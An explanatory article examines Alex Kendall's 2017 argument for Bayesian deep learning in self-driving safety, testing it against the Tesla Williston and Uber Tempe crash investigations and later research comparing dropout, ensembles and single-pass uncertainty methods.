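# Alex Kendall's argument that safe AI needs Bayesian deep learning

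## Kendall's argument in 2017

Alex Kendall is a computer vision researcher who later co-founded the self-driving company Wayve. In 2017, near the end of his doctorate at the University of Cambridge, he argued that deep learning, the technique behind most modern image recognition, was not safe enough for uses such as driving. He said its models did not indicate when an input was outside what they had learned. He proposed using Bayesian deep learning, a group of methods that estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions, usually by treating the network's internal settings as probability distributions. He made this argument in a blog post, in papers with Cambridge colleagues and in talks. His main example was the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016.

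Kendall came to the subject from robotics. In *PhD Thesis*, a 2018 post about his doctorate, he recalls joining a control research group in October 2014. After a few months of reading, he decided that perception held robots back more than control did, and he lobbied to join Roberto Cipolla's computer vision group. He then worked with Cipolla and Vijay Badrinarayanan on SegNet, a neural network that assigns every pixel of a street photograph to a class such as road, pavement or car. Bayesian SegNet, by the same three researchers, added a map of how uncertain the network was about each pixel. Kendall submitted his thesis in November 2017. One of its two guiding observations was that no model can learn everything from data, so models "should be aware of what they do not know".

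### Confidence and uncertainty

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and training changes them until the outputs match the correct answers on a large set of examples. A network that classifies things produces one score per class, then rescales the scores to add up to one. The highest score is not necessarily the probability that the network is right, even though 0.95 for "sky" looks like a 95% chance of sky.

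Reading a network's scores as its confidence can be badly wrong, because the scores add up to one whatever the input is. If a network can recognise only eleven classes of street object and the camera captures a twelfth, the scores are still divided among the eleven, and nothing in the training ensures an even split. Kendall and his Cambridge colleague Yarin Gal, whose thesis was on uncertainty in deep learning, wrote in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) that such scores do not necessarily capture the model's uncertainty. Networks that estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, usually give no confidence figure.

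Kendall distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. For example, according to the University of Cambridge's *New smartphone-based system teaches machines to see*, SegNet's makers trained it mainly on highways and city streets, so it still had some learning to do for snow and desert, although early tests there went well. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input, which more training data cannot fix. If a parked van hides the pavement behind it, the image does not show whether a child is standing there, however many parked vans the network has seen, though a second camera might. In a March 2017 talk at Oxford, *Geometry and Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Kendall called the two kinds "modeling uncertainty" and "sensing uncertainty".

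*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, a paper in OATML's *Bayesian Deep Learning* publication list, has since criticized this division. Its abstract describes existing discussions as incoherent and attributes this to the division being too coarse for all the quantities researchers want to distinguish. Kendall's purpose in 2017 was simpler. He used the division to separate what a car's makers could fix with more data from what they could fix only with better sensors.

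Driving software at the time was typically a modular pipeline, with separate parts for perception (what is around the car), prediction (what those things will do next) and decision (how to steer and brake). End-to-end driving uses software trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving actions. Either design can be used for driverless operation or for driver assistance. Autopilot was driver assistance, so a human driver had to supervise it at all times.

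### The blog post

Kendall, in *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough*, wrote for a general technical audience. The full title continues "We Need Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI". He published the post on his own website, in May 2017 at the earliest, since it draws on a paper that he and two colleagues released that month. The argument has six steps:

1. People often trust deep learning models blindly and assume that their outputs are accurate, although most of these models cannot express uncertainty.
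2. This has already had disastrous consequences twice: in the Tesla crash, where by the manufacturer's account neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed a white trailer against a bright sky, and in July 2015, when Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas.
3. If both systems had assigned high uncertainty to these errors, each might have made a better decision and would likely have avoided disaster.
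4. Older methods of measuring uncertainty, such as Gaussian processes, do not scale to images and video, so these tasks need deep learning.
5. Bayesian deep learning matches the accuracy of the best deep learning and measures uncertainty as well.
6. AI systems should therefore use it.

The fourth step concerns Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. In their common forms, the error bars widen as the input gets farther from those examples, which is the behaviour Kendall wanted. But images are hard to compare. Even the small street images in Kendall and Gal's experiments, at 360 by 480 pixels, contain about half a million colour values each, and two photographs of the same junction at different hours can differ in nearly all of them. Deep networks learn which differences matter, but ordinary ones don't provide these error bars.

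The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Kendall hedges with "may" and "likely". That step also leaves out a stage, since another part of the software would have to receive the high uncertainty figure and respond sensibly, for example by braking. Nor does Kendall say which kind of uncertainty the two systems should have reported, although different kinds have different remedies. His own examples make this hard to settle for the Tesla case. He lists over-exposed regions of an image as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, but a trailer seen from an angle missing from the training data would be a matter of epistemic uncertainty.

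Kendall and Gal state the same premise more boldly at the end of their paper, where they write that both disasters "could have been averted by real-time Bayesian deep learning tools". In the next sentence they leave a real-time method for epistemic uncertainty to future research, so by their own account nobody had yet built the tool that could have averted the crash.

Kendall also claims more in his title than in his text. To show that safe AI *needs* Bayesian deep learning, he would have to rule out every other way of getting usable uncertainty from a deep network, but he discusses only the older methods of step 4. Near the end of the post, he asks why Bayesian deep learning does not already power all AI systems, says he thinks it should, and lists three unsolved research problems.

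The first problem in Kendall's list is speed. The popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty was Monte Carlo dropout, which means running a network many times with different units randomly switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. Kendall says this was keeping such models out of real-time robotics, because a robot that must react at once has no time for repeated runs. He also wanted benchmarks for calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Computer vision had advanced quickly because researchers could compare their systems on shared tests such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but those tests rewarded accuracy. His last request was for better inference, the step that works out which weights the training data support. Monte Carlo dropout could fail where the data pointed to several distinct answers, and he linked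 to Gal's demonstration of such a failure.

The speed problem is more serious than its place in a closing list suggests. Earlier in the post, Kendall recommends modelling epistemic uncertainty for safety-critical applications, because only this kind of uncertainty reveals inputs unlike the training data. For real-time applications he recommends aleatoric uncertainty, which a network can estimate in a single run. A self-driving car is both safety-critical and real-time, so the measure it needed most in 2017 was also the hardest to compute in time.

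### Errors in a pipeline

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017), which Kendall presented at the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, is mainly about how to get from an uncertain prediction to a safer action, a stage the blog post skips. McAllister, Gal and colleagues start with the modular pipeline, in which each part takes the previous part's output as its input, so early mistakes pass to later parts. In their reading of the Tesla crash, perception mistook the side of a trailer for sky, and the error passed to motion planning. They argue that making each part more accurate helps but is not enough, since errors that are tolerable in isolation can accumulate.

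They propose that every part should pass on a probability distribution instead of a single answer, and should be able to accept one from the part before. Robotics already had plenty of methods with probabilistic outputs, but far fewer that took uncertainty as an input, and the authors knew of none for predicting how a road scene will develop. They sketch one possibility, a map of the places that other road users might occupy. The map would spread each detected object over all its possible positions, and give it less weight the more doubtful its existence was. They add that doing this in real time could be extremely difficult. The decision part would then weigh each action by its expected consequences. It could also choose an action to reduce the uncertainty, such as moving to get a better view.

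The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car approaching a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn left across its path. Perception detects the oncoming car but misses that it is in the turning lane or that its indicator is flashing. In a pipeline of ordinary networks, perception passes on a firm answer that the car is not signalling. Prediction then forecasts that the car will drive straight on, decision keeps the self-driving car moving, and the two collide. The Bayesian pipeline may make the same mistake about the indicator from the same sensor data, but perception also passes on the uncertainty in its output. Prediction then computes a probability that the oncoming car will cut across, and decision accounts for the whole range of possible movements and avoids the crash.

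McAllister and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose perception gives a 30% chance that the indicator is flashing, and oncoming drivers turn 90% of the time when they signal and 5% of the time otherwise. The chance of a turn is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 30%. If a turn would cause a collision, slowing down is worthwhile as long as a collision is more than about three times as bad as the delay, and it is far worse than that. In the ordinary pipeline, perception rounds its 30% down to "not signalling", prediction rounds the remaining 5% chance of a turn down to "straight on", and the decision component receives no sign of danger.

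The example assumes that perception will be unsure when it is wrong, which is the point most in need of proof. If its estimate for the indicator were 1% instead of 30%, the chance of a turn would fall to about 6%, barely more than if perception had ruled the indicator out. The authors warn that existing approximations can understate a model's uncertainty, and Kendall's slides for the talk list "Models often underestimate uncertainty" among the open problems. The comparison also changes two things at once. One pipeline uses ordinary networks and passes on firm answers, while the other uses Bayesian ones and passes on probabilities. Engineers could also pass on an ordinary network's scores, and that alone would provide some of the benefit at the junction.

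### Why Bayesian methods

One of the other ways to measure uncertainty in 2017 was the deep ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately on the same task and their disagreement is the measure. McAllister and colleagues discuss ensembling in three sentences. They say that uncertainties from such techniques cannot necessarily be combined in a meaningful way, though a long pipeline has to combine them. They add that these techniques do not necessarily capture the kind of uncertainty that safety requires. For this second objection they refer to a later section, which explains epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty but does not return to ensembles. Both objections rest on a more general claim that a rational agent must hold its beliefs as Bayesian probabilities.

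This only weakly supports the "need" in Kendall's title, because an ensemble's averaged scores are also probabilities, and a prediction component could use them like any others. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, goes further and calls it a misunderstanding that deep ensembles and Bayesian methods compete. On that view, the 2017 paper dismissed a method that could have supported its case.

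The paper also recommends Bayesian deep learning for every part of the pipeline because engineers could then train the parts together. Separate modules are easier to test, but a perception module trained alone might learn to outline the clouds as carefully as the vehicle directly ahead, because its training doesn't indicate which matters for driving. Joint training supplies that signal but needs much more data, so the paper suggests training the parts separately first and then tuning them together. In the talk, Kendall favoured end-to-end driving more strongly. One slide breaks the pipeline into seven hand-built functions, from object detection to control, and the next reads "This doesn't scale…". The concluding slide narrows the blog post's thesis to "we need Bayesian deep learning for safe autonomous vehicles".

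### Interpretability and compliance

The paper's three themes were safety, interpretability and compliance. The last two concern whether passengers feel safe, which McAllister and colleagues thought was as necessary for adoption as safety itself. An interpretable car can show what it observes and why it acts. If a passenger asks why it suddenly moved left, the car should give a simple answer, such as that it was giving a cyclist more space. The same information would help engineers check the system against safety standards and help insurers assign liability after a crash. End-to-end systems have no separate modules to inspect, so the paper proposes extra outputs that people can read, such as the car's estimates of depth and motion.

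The car could also display its uncertainty as a heat map over the camera image, or sound an alarm when it cannot determine what to do and the passenger has to take control. The alarm is an odd proposal for a paper about fully autonomous vehicles, since it depends on a passenger who is able and ready to drive.

Compliance covers both passengers' wishes and the law. A passenger might want the car to slow down or leave a cyclist more room, and the car should comply only if the request is safe and legal. Learning one person's preferences is hard because nobody will supply thousands of training examples, so the authors called for methods that learn from very few. They had less to offer on building traffic law into a deep learning system, which required joining logical rules to learned networks. They described research on this as "extremely sparse".

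## Whether uncertainty estimates would have prevented the accidents he cited

Kendall's argument depends on the claim that the software in two accidents would probably have made better decisions if it had reported high uncertainty. In 2017, two American agencies published detailed reports on one of them, the Tesla crash. They attribute the car's failure to brake mainly to what its makers had designed it to detect, and the crash itself mainly to the two drivers.

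### The bright sky

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was traveling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's lane. The car ran under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found no sign that either the car or its driver had braked (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017).

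The bright-sky explanation in Kendall's blog post comes from a Tesla statement that Traffic Technology Today reprinted on 1 July 2016. In their paper, Kendall and Gal presented it as a finding that the software's perception system had confused the trailer with the sky. They cited the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *ODI Resume* (2017), but that report does not mention the sky.

The other evidence neither confirms Tesla's explanation nor rules it out. The NTSB found that the weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car, and a driver who had been following the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem. *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018), a presentation on NHTSA's crash investigation, describes visibility as clear and unobstructed. So the sun was not shining into the camera, but it was lighting the side of a white trailer, which may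 well have looked much like the sky around it.

In a second explanation, Tesla told Electrek that the trailer's high, white side, combined with a radar signature much like an overhead sign's, had kept automatic braking from activating. On this account, the radar contributed to the failure as well as the camera.

### What the car could detect

NHTSA attributed the failure to the design of the braking system. Automatic emergency braking in 2016 was meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and Tesla's version braked only if the camera and the radar agreed. The camera system used a Mobileye chip and relied on a large set of images of the rears of vehicles, so the side of a trailer would not count as a true target. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the truck was crossing. When NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively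 to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. The agency found no defect because the system was not meant to brake for crossing vehicles.

This supports part of Kendall's diagnosis. A trailer seen from the side was an unfamiliar input for a camera system trained on the rears of vehicles, and epistemic uncertainty is supposed to reveal such inputs.

But a detector can confidently miss a danger if its designers set it too narrow a task. One that looks for the rears of vehicles treats everything else, including trees, bridges and sky, as "not a target". The side of a trailer is not the rear of a vehicle, so "not a target" was in a sense the right answer. A Bayesian version of the detector might have given the same answer with little uncertainty, depending on what else the training images contained.

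The car also had a crude way of handling objects it could not classify. According to the NTSB, the cruise control could brake for an object that the camera had detected but not recognised as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. Even if the camera system had flagged the trailer as an unknown object, the car would not have braked without a matching radar detection, and Tesla said the radar signal looked like an overhead sign. The car's data contained no record that it had detected the truck at all.

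Kendall and Gal's statement that Bayesian tools could have averted the crash is a conjecture. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but they came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody can run a Bayesian network on the camera's view of the trailer. Researchers could test the conjecture only on other images of crossing trailers.

### Who would have acted on a warning

A warning prevents a crash only if the driver or the software acts on it. The driver had time to act. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the impact, and the NTSB put the upper limit at 10.4 seconds. A car at 74 mph covers about 230 metres in seven seconds and can stop in about 80 metres if it brakes hard on a dry road.

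The driver was not paying attention, however, for reasons the NTSB could not determine. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and during that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It displayed seven reminders to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime, so he presumably responded to the first one each time.

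This supports Kendall somewhat, because it suggests that the driver would have reacted to an uncertainty alarm too. But according to NHTSA, the louder chime came ten seconds after the first, so he could have taken nearly that long to react, and the truck may have been visible for only seven seconds. The NTSB also pointed out that a hand on the wheel doesn't show that a driver is looking at the road.

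The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The road at Williston had junctions and driveways. Tesla's software could identify the type of road from maps and satellite positioning, but it did not use this information to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Autopilot would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on the Williston road.

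The NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the roads and conditions engineers designed them for. For this crash, that was a simpler remedy than Kendall's. Minutes before the truck appeared, a map could have shown that the road had crossing traffic, without estimating what the camera system had failed to learn. But maps don't show fallen ladders or strangely shaped vehicles, so these safeguards would still leave some unfamiliar inputs to deal with.

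### False alarms

If the driver is not watching the road, the car has to respond. The simplest rule would be to brake whenever the software's uncertainty is high, but roads have many harmless things that are hard to interpret from sensor data. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), published four months after the crash, called false alarms "the big problem" in using radar to stop a car. On radar, a discarded drinks can with its hollow end facing the car may look like a large obstacle, and a sign above a rise in the road can seem to be directly in the car's path.

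A simple calculation shows the scale of the problem. Tesla's radar took a snapshot every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour. Suppose the software checks its uncertainty at every snapshot and sometimes raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The error rates in this table are invented for illustration:

| Harmless snapshots that raise an alarm | False alarms |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 360 an hour |
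| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 an hour |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 28 hours |

Fatal crashes are far rarer than this. In the statement reprinted by Traffic Technology Today, Tesla said the death in Williston was the first known in just over 130 million miles of driving on Autopilot. At an average of 60 mph, that is about 2.2 million hours, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce nearly 8 million false alarms in that time. The comparison is a little unfair because an alarm could also prevent nonfatal crashes, but a car that brakes hard for no reason can also cause a crash.

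The calculation also treats each snapshot as a separate chance of error. Some false signals last for only one snapshot, and the software can remove them by waiting for several snapshots to show the same thing. But an overhead sign may look like an obstacle in every snapshot until the car is almost beneath it, so waiting would not help.

Tesla planned to match its cars' response to the probability of a collision. At first, the cars would only record when they would have braked, and the company would compare this with what their drivers did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of things to ignore. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would begin to brake mildly on radar alone, reaching full force when a collision was about 99.99% certain. This resembles McAllister and colleagues' proposal to pass uncertainty on to the decision stage,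 although Tesla's plan concerned radar and did not depend on a Bayesian neural network.

Mild braking does little harm when an alarm is false, and at Williston it might have been enough to prevent the crash. The car struck the truck about 45 feet behind its front end, with 26 feet of trailer still to clear the car's path. If the truck was moving at 15 mph, which is a guess, it needed about 1.3 more seconds to do so. The car could have arrived that much later by slowing by 4.5 mph each second, starting a little over five seconds before the impact. Kendall's claim is therefore physically plausible, provided the software had flagged the truck early and its makers had let it slow down in response.

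### Google Photos

Kendall's other example was the Google Photos classifier that labelled two Black people as gorillas. A warning of high uncertainty would have been easier to act on here than in a car, because a photo app can leave a picture unlabelled when uncertainty is high, and a false alarm barely inconveniences the user.

It is less clear that the classifier would have been unsure. If it had learned from too few photographs of Black people, its epistemic uncertainty should have been high, but a network with that gap in its training can still be confidently wrong. More representative training data would address the gap directly, and testing the classifier separately on people with different skin tones could have exposed the error before release. An uncertainty threshold might have suppressed the offensive label, but the app would still have been worse at recognising some users than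 others.

### The Tempe crash

In a later crash, the software produced signs of uncertainty but made no good use of them. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the automated system was controlling the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat.

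The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the NTSB's findings. It then changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict her path. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what went wrong:

- The system reset its tracking at each new classification, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.
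- At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around what it took to be a stationary object. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan.
- Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because these were known to behave erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually.
- The system alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

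The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019).

The changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty, and the system produced them without any Bayesian method. McAllister and colleagues' proposal might have used that sign. If the perception system had passed on a probability for each possible label and tracked her position continuously, the prediction system would have had several seconds of evidence that something was moving towards the car's lane. The right response was to slow down whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. A car at 40 mph can stop in about 23 metres on a dry road, a distance it covers in 1.3 seconds at that speed, so the car could have waited for better evidence and still stopped.

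Better uncertainty estimates would not have fixed every problem in the Uber crash. The NTSB found that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers, according to Smart Cities Dive. If the prediction system assumes that pedestrians never cross outside a crosswalk, it will assign zero probability to a pedestrian stepping into the road there, even if it has identified her as a pedestrian with 90% probability. Better estimates also could not have made the car brake hard while its emergency braking was off. The developers had turned off emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so they would have needed a more reliable system before the car could safely act on the estimates.

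Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Some of the failures were outside the software. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test vehicle to one, and the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune.

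### Uncertainty in safety engineering

Safety engineers usually start from a hazard, such as a truck crossing the car's path. They work out what the system must do to avoid it and how often it can be allowed to fail. An uncertainty estimate could serve as a monitor that triggers a set response, such as mild braking. Engineers would then have to measure how often the monitor misses dangerous objects and how often it raises false alarms. Tesla's plan for radar included one safe way to measure false alarms, which was to record when the car would have braked before allowing it to brake.

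Engineers could also use uncertainty estimates during development, by running a network over recorded drives and examining the images with the highest uncertainty. The network would not have to work in real time, and a false alarm would take an engineer a few seconds to dismiss instead of causing an emergency stop. If trailers crossing at junctions had stood out in the recordings, Tesla and its suppliers would have had a reason before the Williston crash to collect more images of them or to keep Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic.

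## How the method works and how well it has performed

A perception system's warning is useful only if the system is wrong and the car still has time to respond. Kendall and Gal built a network that estimates both kinds of uncertainty. It learns to predict aleatoric uncertainty as an extra output and uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### Learning which inputs are noisy

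An ordinary depth network looks at an image and outputs one number per pixel, the estimated distance. Kendall and Gal's network outputs two, the distance and a variance σ², which is large where the distance is likely to be far out. Nobody has to label the training images with the right variance. The network learns it from the penalty it receives for each pixel in training:

r²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here r is the error in the estimated distance. A high variance shrinks the first term, so a large error costs less where the network has predicted high uncertainty. The second term makes high variance expensive, which stops the network from predicting it everywhere. The table works this out for two errors:

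| Predicted variance σ² | Penalty for an error of 4 metres | Penalty for an error of 0.5 metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.89 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.30 |

For the 4-metre error the penalty is lowest at a variance of 16, the square of the error. (Kendall's blog post prints the formula with the error unsquared, but the paper squares it. For the experiments, he and Gal used a related version based on the absolute error.)

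The network has to output the variance without access to the error, so it learns which kinds of pixel usually have large errors. In the tests, these were distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects. Training also gives less weight to errors on such pixels, which makes the network less sensitive to bad labels.

For classification, Kendall and Gal have the network predict how much random noise to add to its class scores, then average the results over many draws of that noise. This takes little time because the network runs only once.

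The network learned to estimate variance from its training images, so on an unfamiliar input its variance estimate is no more reliable than its distance estimate.

### Comparing repeated answers

A fully Bayesian network would average the predictions from every setting of its weights that fits the training data, giving more plausible settings more influence. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, but Monte Carlo dropout approximates it with relatively little computation. Engineers already used dropout, which randomly turns off units, during training so that a network would not depend too heavily on any one unit. They normally stopped using it afterwards. Kendall and Gal left it on, dropping a fifth of the units after each convolutional layer and running the network 50 times on each image.

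With T passes, each giving a distance y and a variance σ², the total variance is approximately:

(mean of y²) − (mean of y)² + (mean of σ²)

The first two terms measure the epistemic part and the last term measures the aleatoric part. If four passes give distances to an object of 10, 12, 8 and 10 metres, the mean of the squares is 102 and the square of the mean is 100, so the epistemic variance is 2. If the passes give 4, 20, 9 and 15 metres, the epistemic variance is 180.5 − 144, or 36.5.

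The method relies on training to make the thinned-out networks give similar predictions on familiar inputs, while leaving their predictions free to differ on others. But nothing ensures that they will differ. The networks share most of their weights, and if they all classify a trailer as sky, the spread of their predictions will be small.

### The 2017 experiments

Kendall and Gal tested the method on labelling every pixel of an image and on estimating depth. On CamVid, a set of road scenes with 367 training images, their plain network scored 67.1 for the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. Adding aleatoric uncertainty raised this to 67.4, adding epistemic uncertainty to 67.2, and adding both to 67.5. For depth on Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes with 400 training images, adding both kinds of uncertainty cut the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but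 another measure, which gives more weight to large errors, got slightly worse.

These gains are small, though accuracy was never the main reason for wanting uncertainty. A more relevant experiment varied how much of Make3D the network trained on, then tested it on more Make3D images and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes:

| Training images | Test images | Mean epistemic variance | Mean aleatoric variance |
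| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 2.78 | 0.485 |
| Half | Make3D | 4.38 | 0.521 |
| A quarter | Make3D | 7.73 | 0.506 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 4.87 | 0.461 |
| A quarter | NYUv2 | 15.0 | 0.388 |

Epistemic variance fell with more training data and rose on unfamiliar images, as Kendall's argument requires, while aleatoric variance changed little. One of the paper's illustrations also fits the argument, since the network fails to mark out a footpath and only the epistemic map shows raised uncertainty there.

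But the table contains only averages, and a car's software has to assess one image at a time. Although the average rose by 75% from Make3D to NYUv2, many unfamiliar images could still score lower than many familiar ones. Kendall and Gal did not report what share of unfamiliar images a given threshold would detect, or how many false alarms it would cause. Living rooms are also an easy test for a network trained on outdoor images, because they differ from those images much more than a trailer crossing a sunny highway differs from ordinary traffic.

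In their conclusion, they recommend epistemic uncertainty for safety, but aleatoric uncertainty when there is a lot of data, because the data mostly remove the epistemic kind. These recommendations seem to conflict for a self-driving car, which must be safe and is trained on a lot of data. They are compatible only because the data remove most epistemic uncertainty on average, not for every image. A million more pictures of the rears of cars will lower the average but do little for a trailer seen from the side. If one image in 100,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, it hardly affects the average but could cause a crash.

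### The cost of repeated runs

Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process an image on a graphics card of the time. Fifty passes took about 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds, because the card had too little memory to run them side by side. The Tesla at Williston, moving at 74 mph, would have travelled about 250 metres in that time, and the truck may have been visible for only seven seconds. Some networks use dropout only in their last few layers, and repeated runs of those take much less computation.

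In *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference*, Carvalho, Clark and colleagues (2020) cut the computation to a single pass by using Gaussian processes, the older method that Kendall had said could not scale to images. Their network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian process directly. During training, they also feed it images with added noise and push its predictions on these towards a broad starting distribution, so that it learns to give high variance for inputs unlike the training data. Depth estimation on Make3D took 51 milliseconds, in which a car at 74 mph travels less than two metres. Fifty passes of dropout took 2,616 milliseconds on the same hardware.

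The single-pass method was slightly better calibrated than dropout on both CamVid and Make3D. It was more accurate at labelling road scenes but less accurate at estimating depth, with a relative error of 0.264 against dropout's 0.210. In one depth image, dropout was overconfident about the sky and the single-pass method was not. The calibration scores did not reflect this difference because they excluded everything more than 70 metres away. Carvalho and colleagues could not reproduce Kendall and Gal's results with the original training procedure. In their runs on CamVid, dropout scored slightly below a plain network.

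Researchers still choose methods partly for speed. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on end-to-end driving, notes that using ensembles to estimate epistemic uncertainty requires training several models and greatly increases the computation needed in deployment. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes the computation needed for repeated passes as unattractive for self-driving, and instead combines sensor data using a variance predicted in one pass. This approach is close to Kendall's 2017 advice for real-time systems and has the same drawback with unfamiliar inputs.

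### Deep ensembles against dropout

In 2019, two studies compared dropout with deep ensembles on inputs that differed from the training data. In one, *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön described Kendall and Gal's earlier results as "mainly qualitative" and designed a harder test. They trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on real ones. They measured calibration and whether the most uncertain pixels had the largest errors. They repeated the training many times and varied the number of networks in the ensembles and the number of dropout passes.

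Ensembles did better than dropout on both measures in both tasks, labelling pixels and filling in sparse depth readings. In the depth task, dropout's calibration got worse with more passes. In the labelling task, ensembles went from overconfident to slightly too cautious as they grew, while dropout was still somewhat overconfident at 16 passes.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared more methods on photographs from ImageNet. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. For each of the 80 combinations they calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the gap that three-quarters of the combinations stayed within:

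| Method | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.164 |
| Bayesian treatment of the last layer only | 0.148 |
| Confidence rescaled after training | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 networks | 0.053 |

A gap of 0.164 means that a network's confidence is off by about 16 percentage points on average. The ensemble cut this gap by two-thirds. More weights alone do not explain its advantage, because doubling the width of a single network did not help with strong distortions on the smaller CIFAR-10 images. About five networks gave most of the benefit. Dropout also gained little beyond five passes. At Kendall and Gal's speed, five passes would take 0.75 seconds, during which a car at 74 mph travels about 25 metres.

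Every method got worse as the distortions got stronger, so the uncertainty estimates were less reliable in the conditions where a car would most need them. Results were worse still on wholly unfamiliar inputs. When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of other characters, most methods gave confident answers. In a test with bacterial DNA, where many sequences came from classes absent from the training data, ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were right.

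### Uncertainty in learned driving

Two of Kendall's 2017 co-authors, Gal and Rowan McAllister, later helped test whether epistemic uncertainty improves driving itself. For *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver in one simulated town. Each network scores a possible path by how likely the expert would be to take it. A cautious planner then chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three networks score one path 9, 8 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first path has the higher average, but the cautious planner chooses the second because one network rates the first as very unlike expert driving.

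They tested the system on kinds of road that were missing from its training. The figures are percentages of trips completed without a crash or traffic violation:

| Road | Single network | Ensemble, highest score | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd-angled turns | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 70 | 75 | 98 | 88 |
| Roundabouts | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 |

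The method in the second column also uses an ensemble, but it relies on whichever network's assessment is most favourable, and at roundabouts it did worse than a single network. So the improvement came from how the planner handled disagreement between the networks, a stage that Kendall's blog post skipped. The test was small, with 40 to 70 trips for each type of road shown here, and the difference on odd-angled turns is within the margin of error.

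Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crashes for each method and checked the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. They found that disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning sign, but the single network's own score was not. They acknowledge that measuring uncertainty does not always allow the car to recover, and 58% of the roundabout trips still failed with the cautious planner. For such cases, they suggest handing control to a human or switching to a safe default. Speed was also a problem. Choosing from a fixed list of paths was 20 times faster than searching for the best one, but worked noticeably worse on unfamiliar roads.

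More recent work uses uncertainty at several points in learned driving. *SUPER-AD* (2025) adds noise to class scores, much as Kendall and Gal did, to map where the road is uncertain, and feeds the map to the planner. It reports significantly fewer cases of driving off the road. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) applies five-pass dropout to simulated cars that learn by driving among copies of themselves. It separately measures how much the passes differ in their choice of action and in their estimate of how good the car's situation is. It uses these measures only in training, to generate rewards, so the finished system needs only one pass but cannot warn that a situation is unfamiliar.

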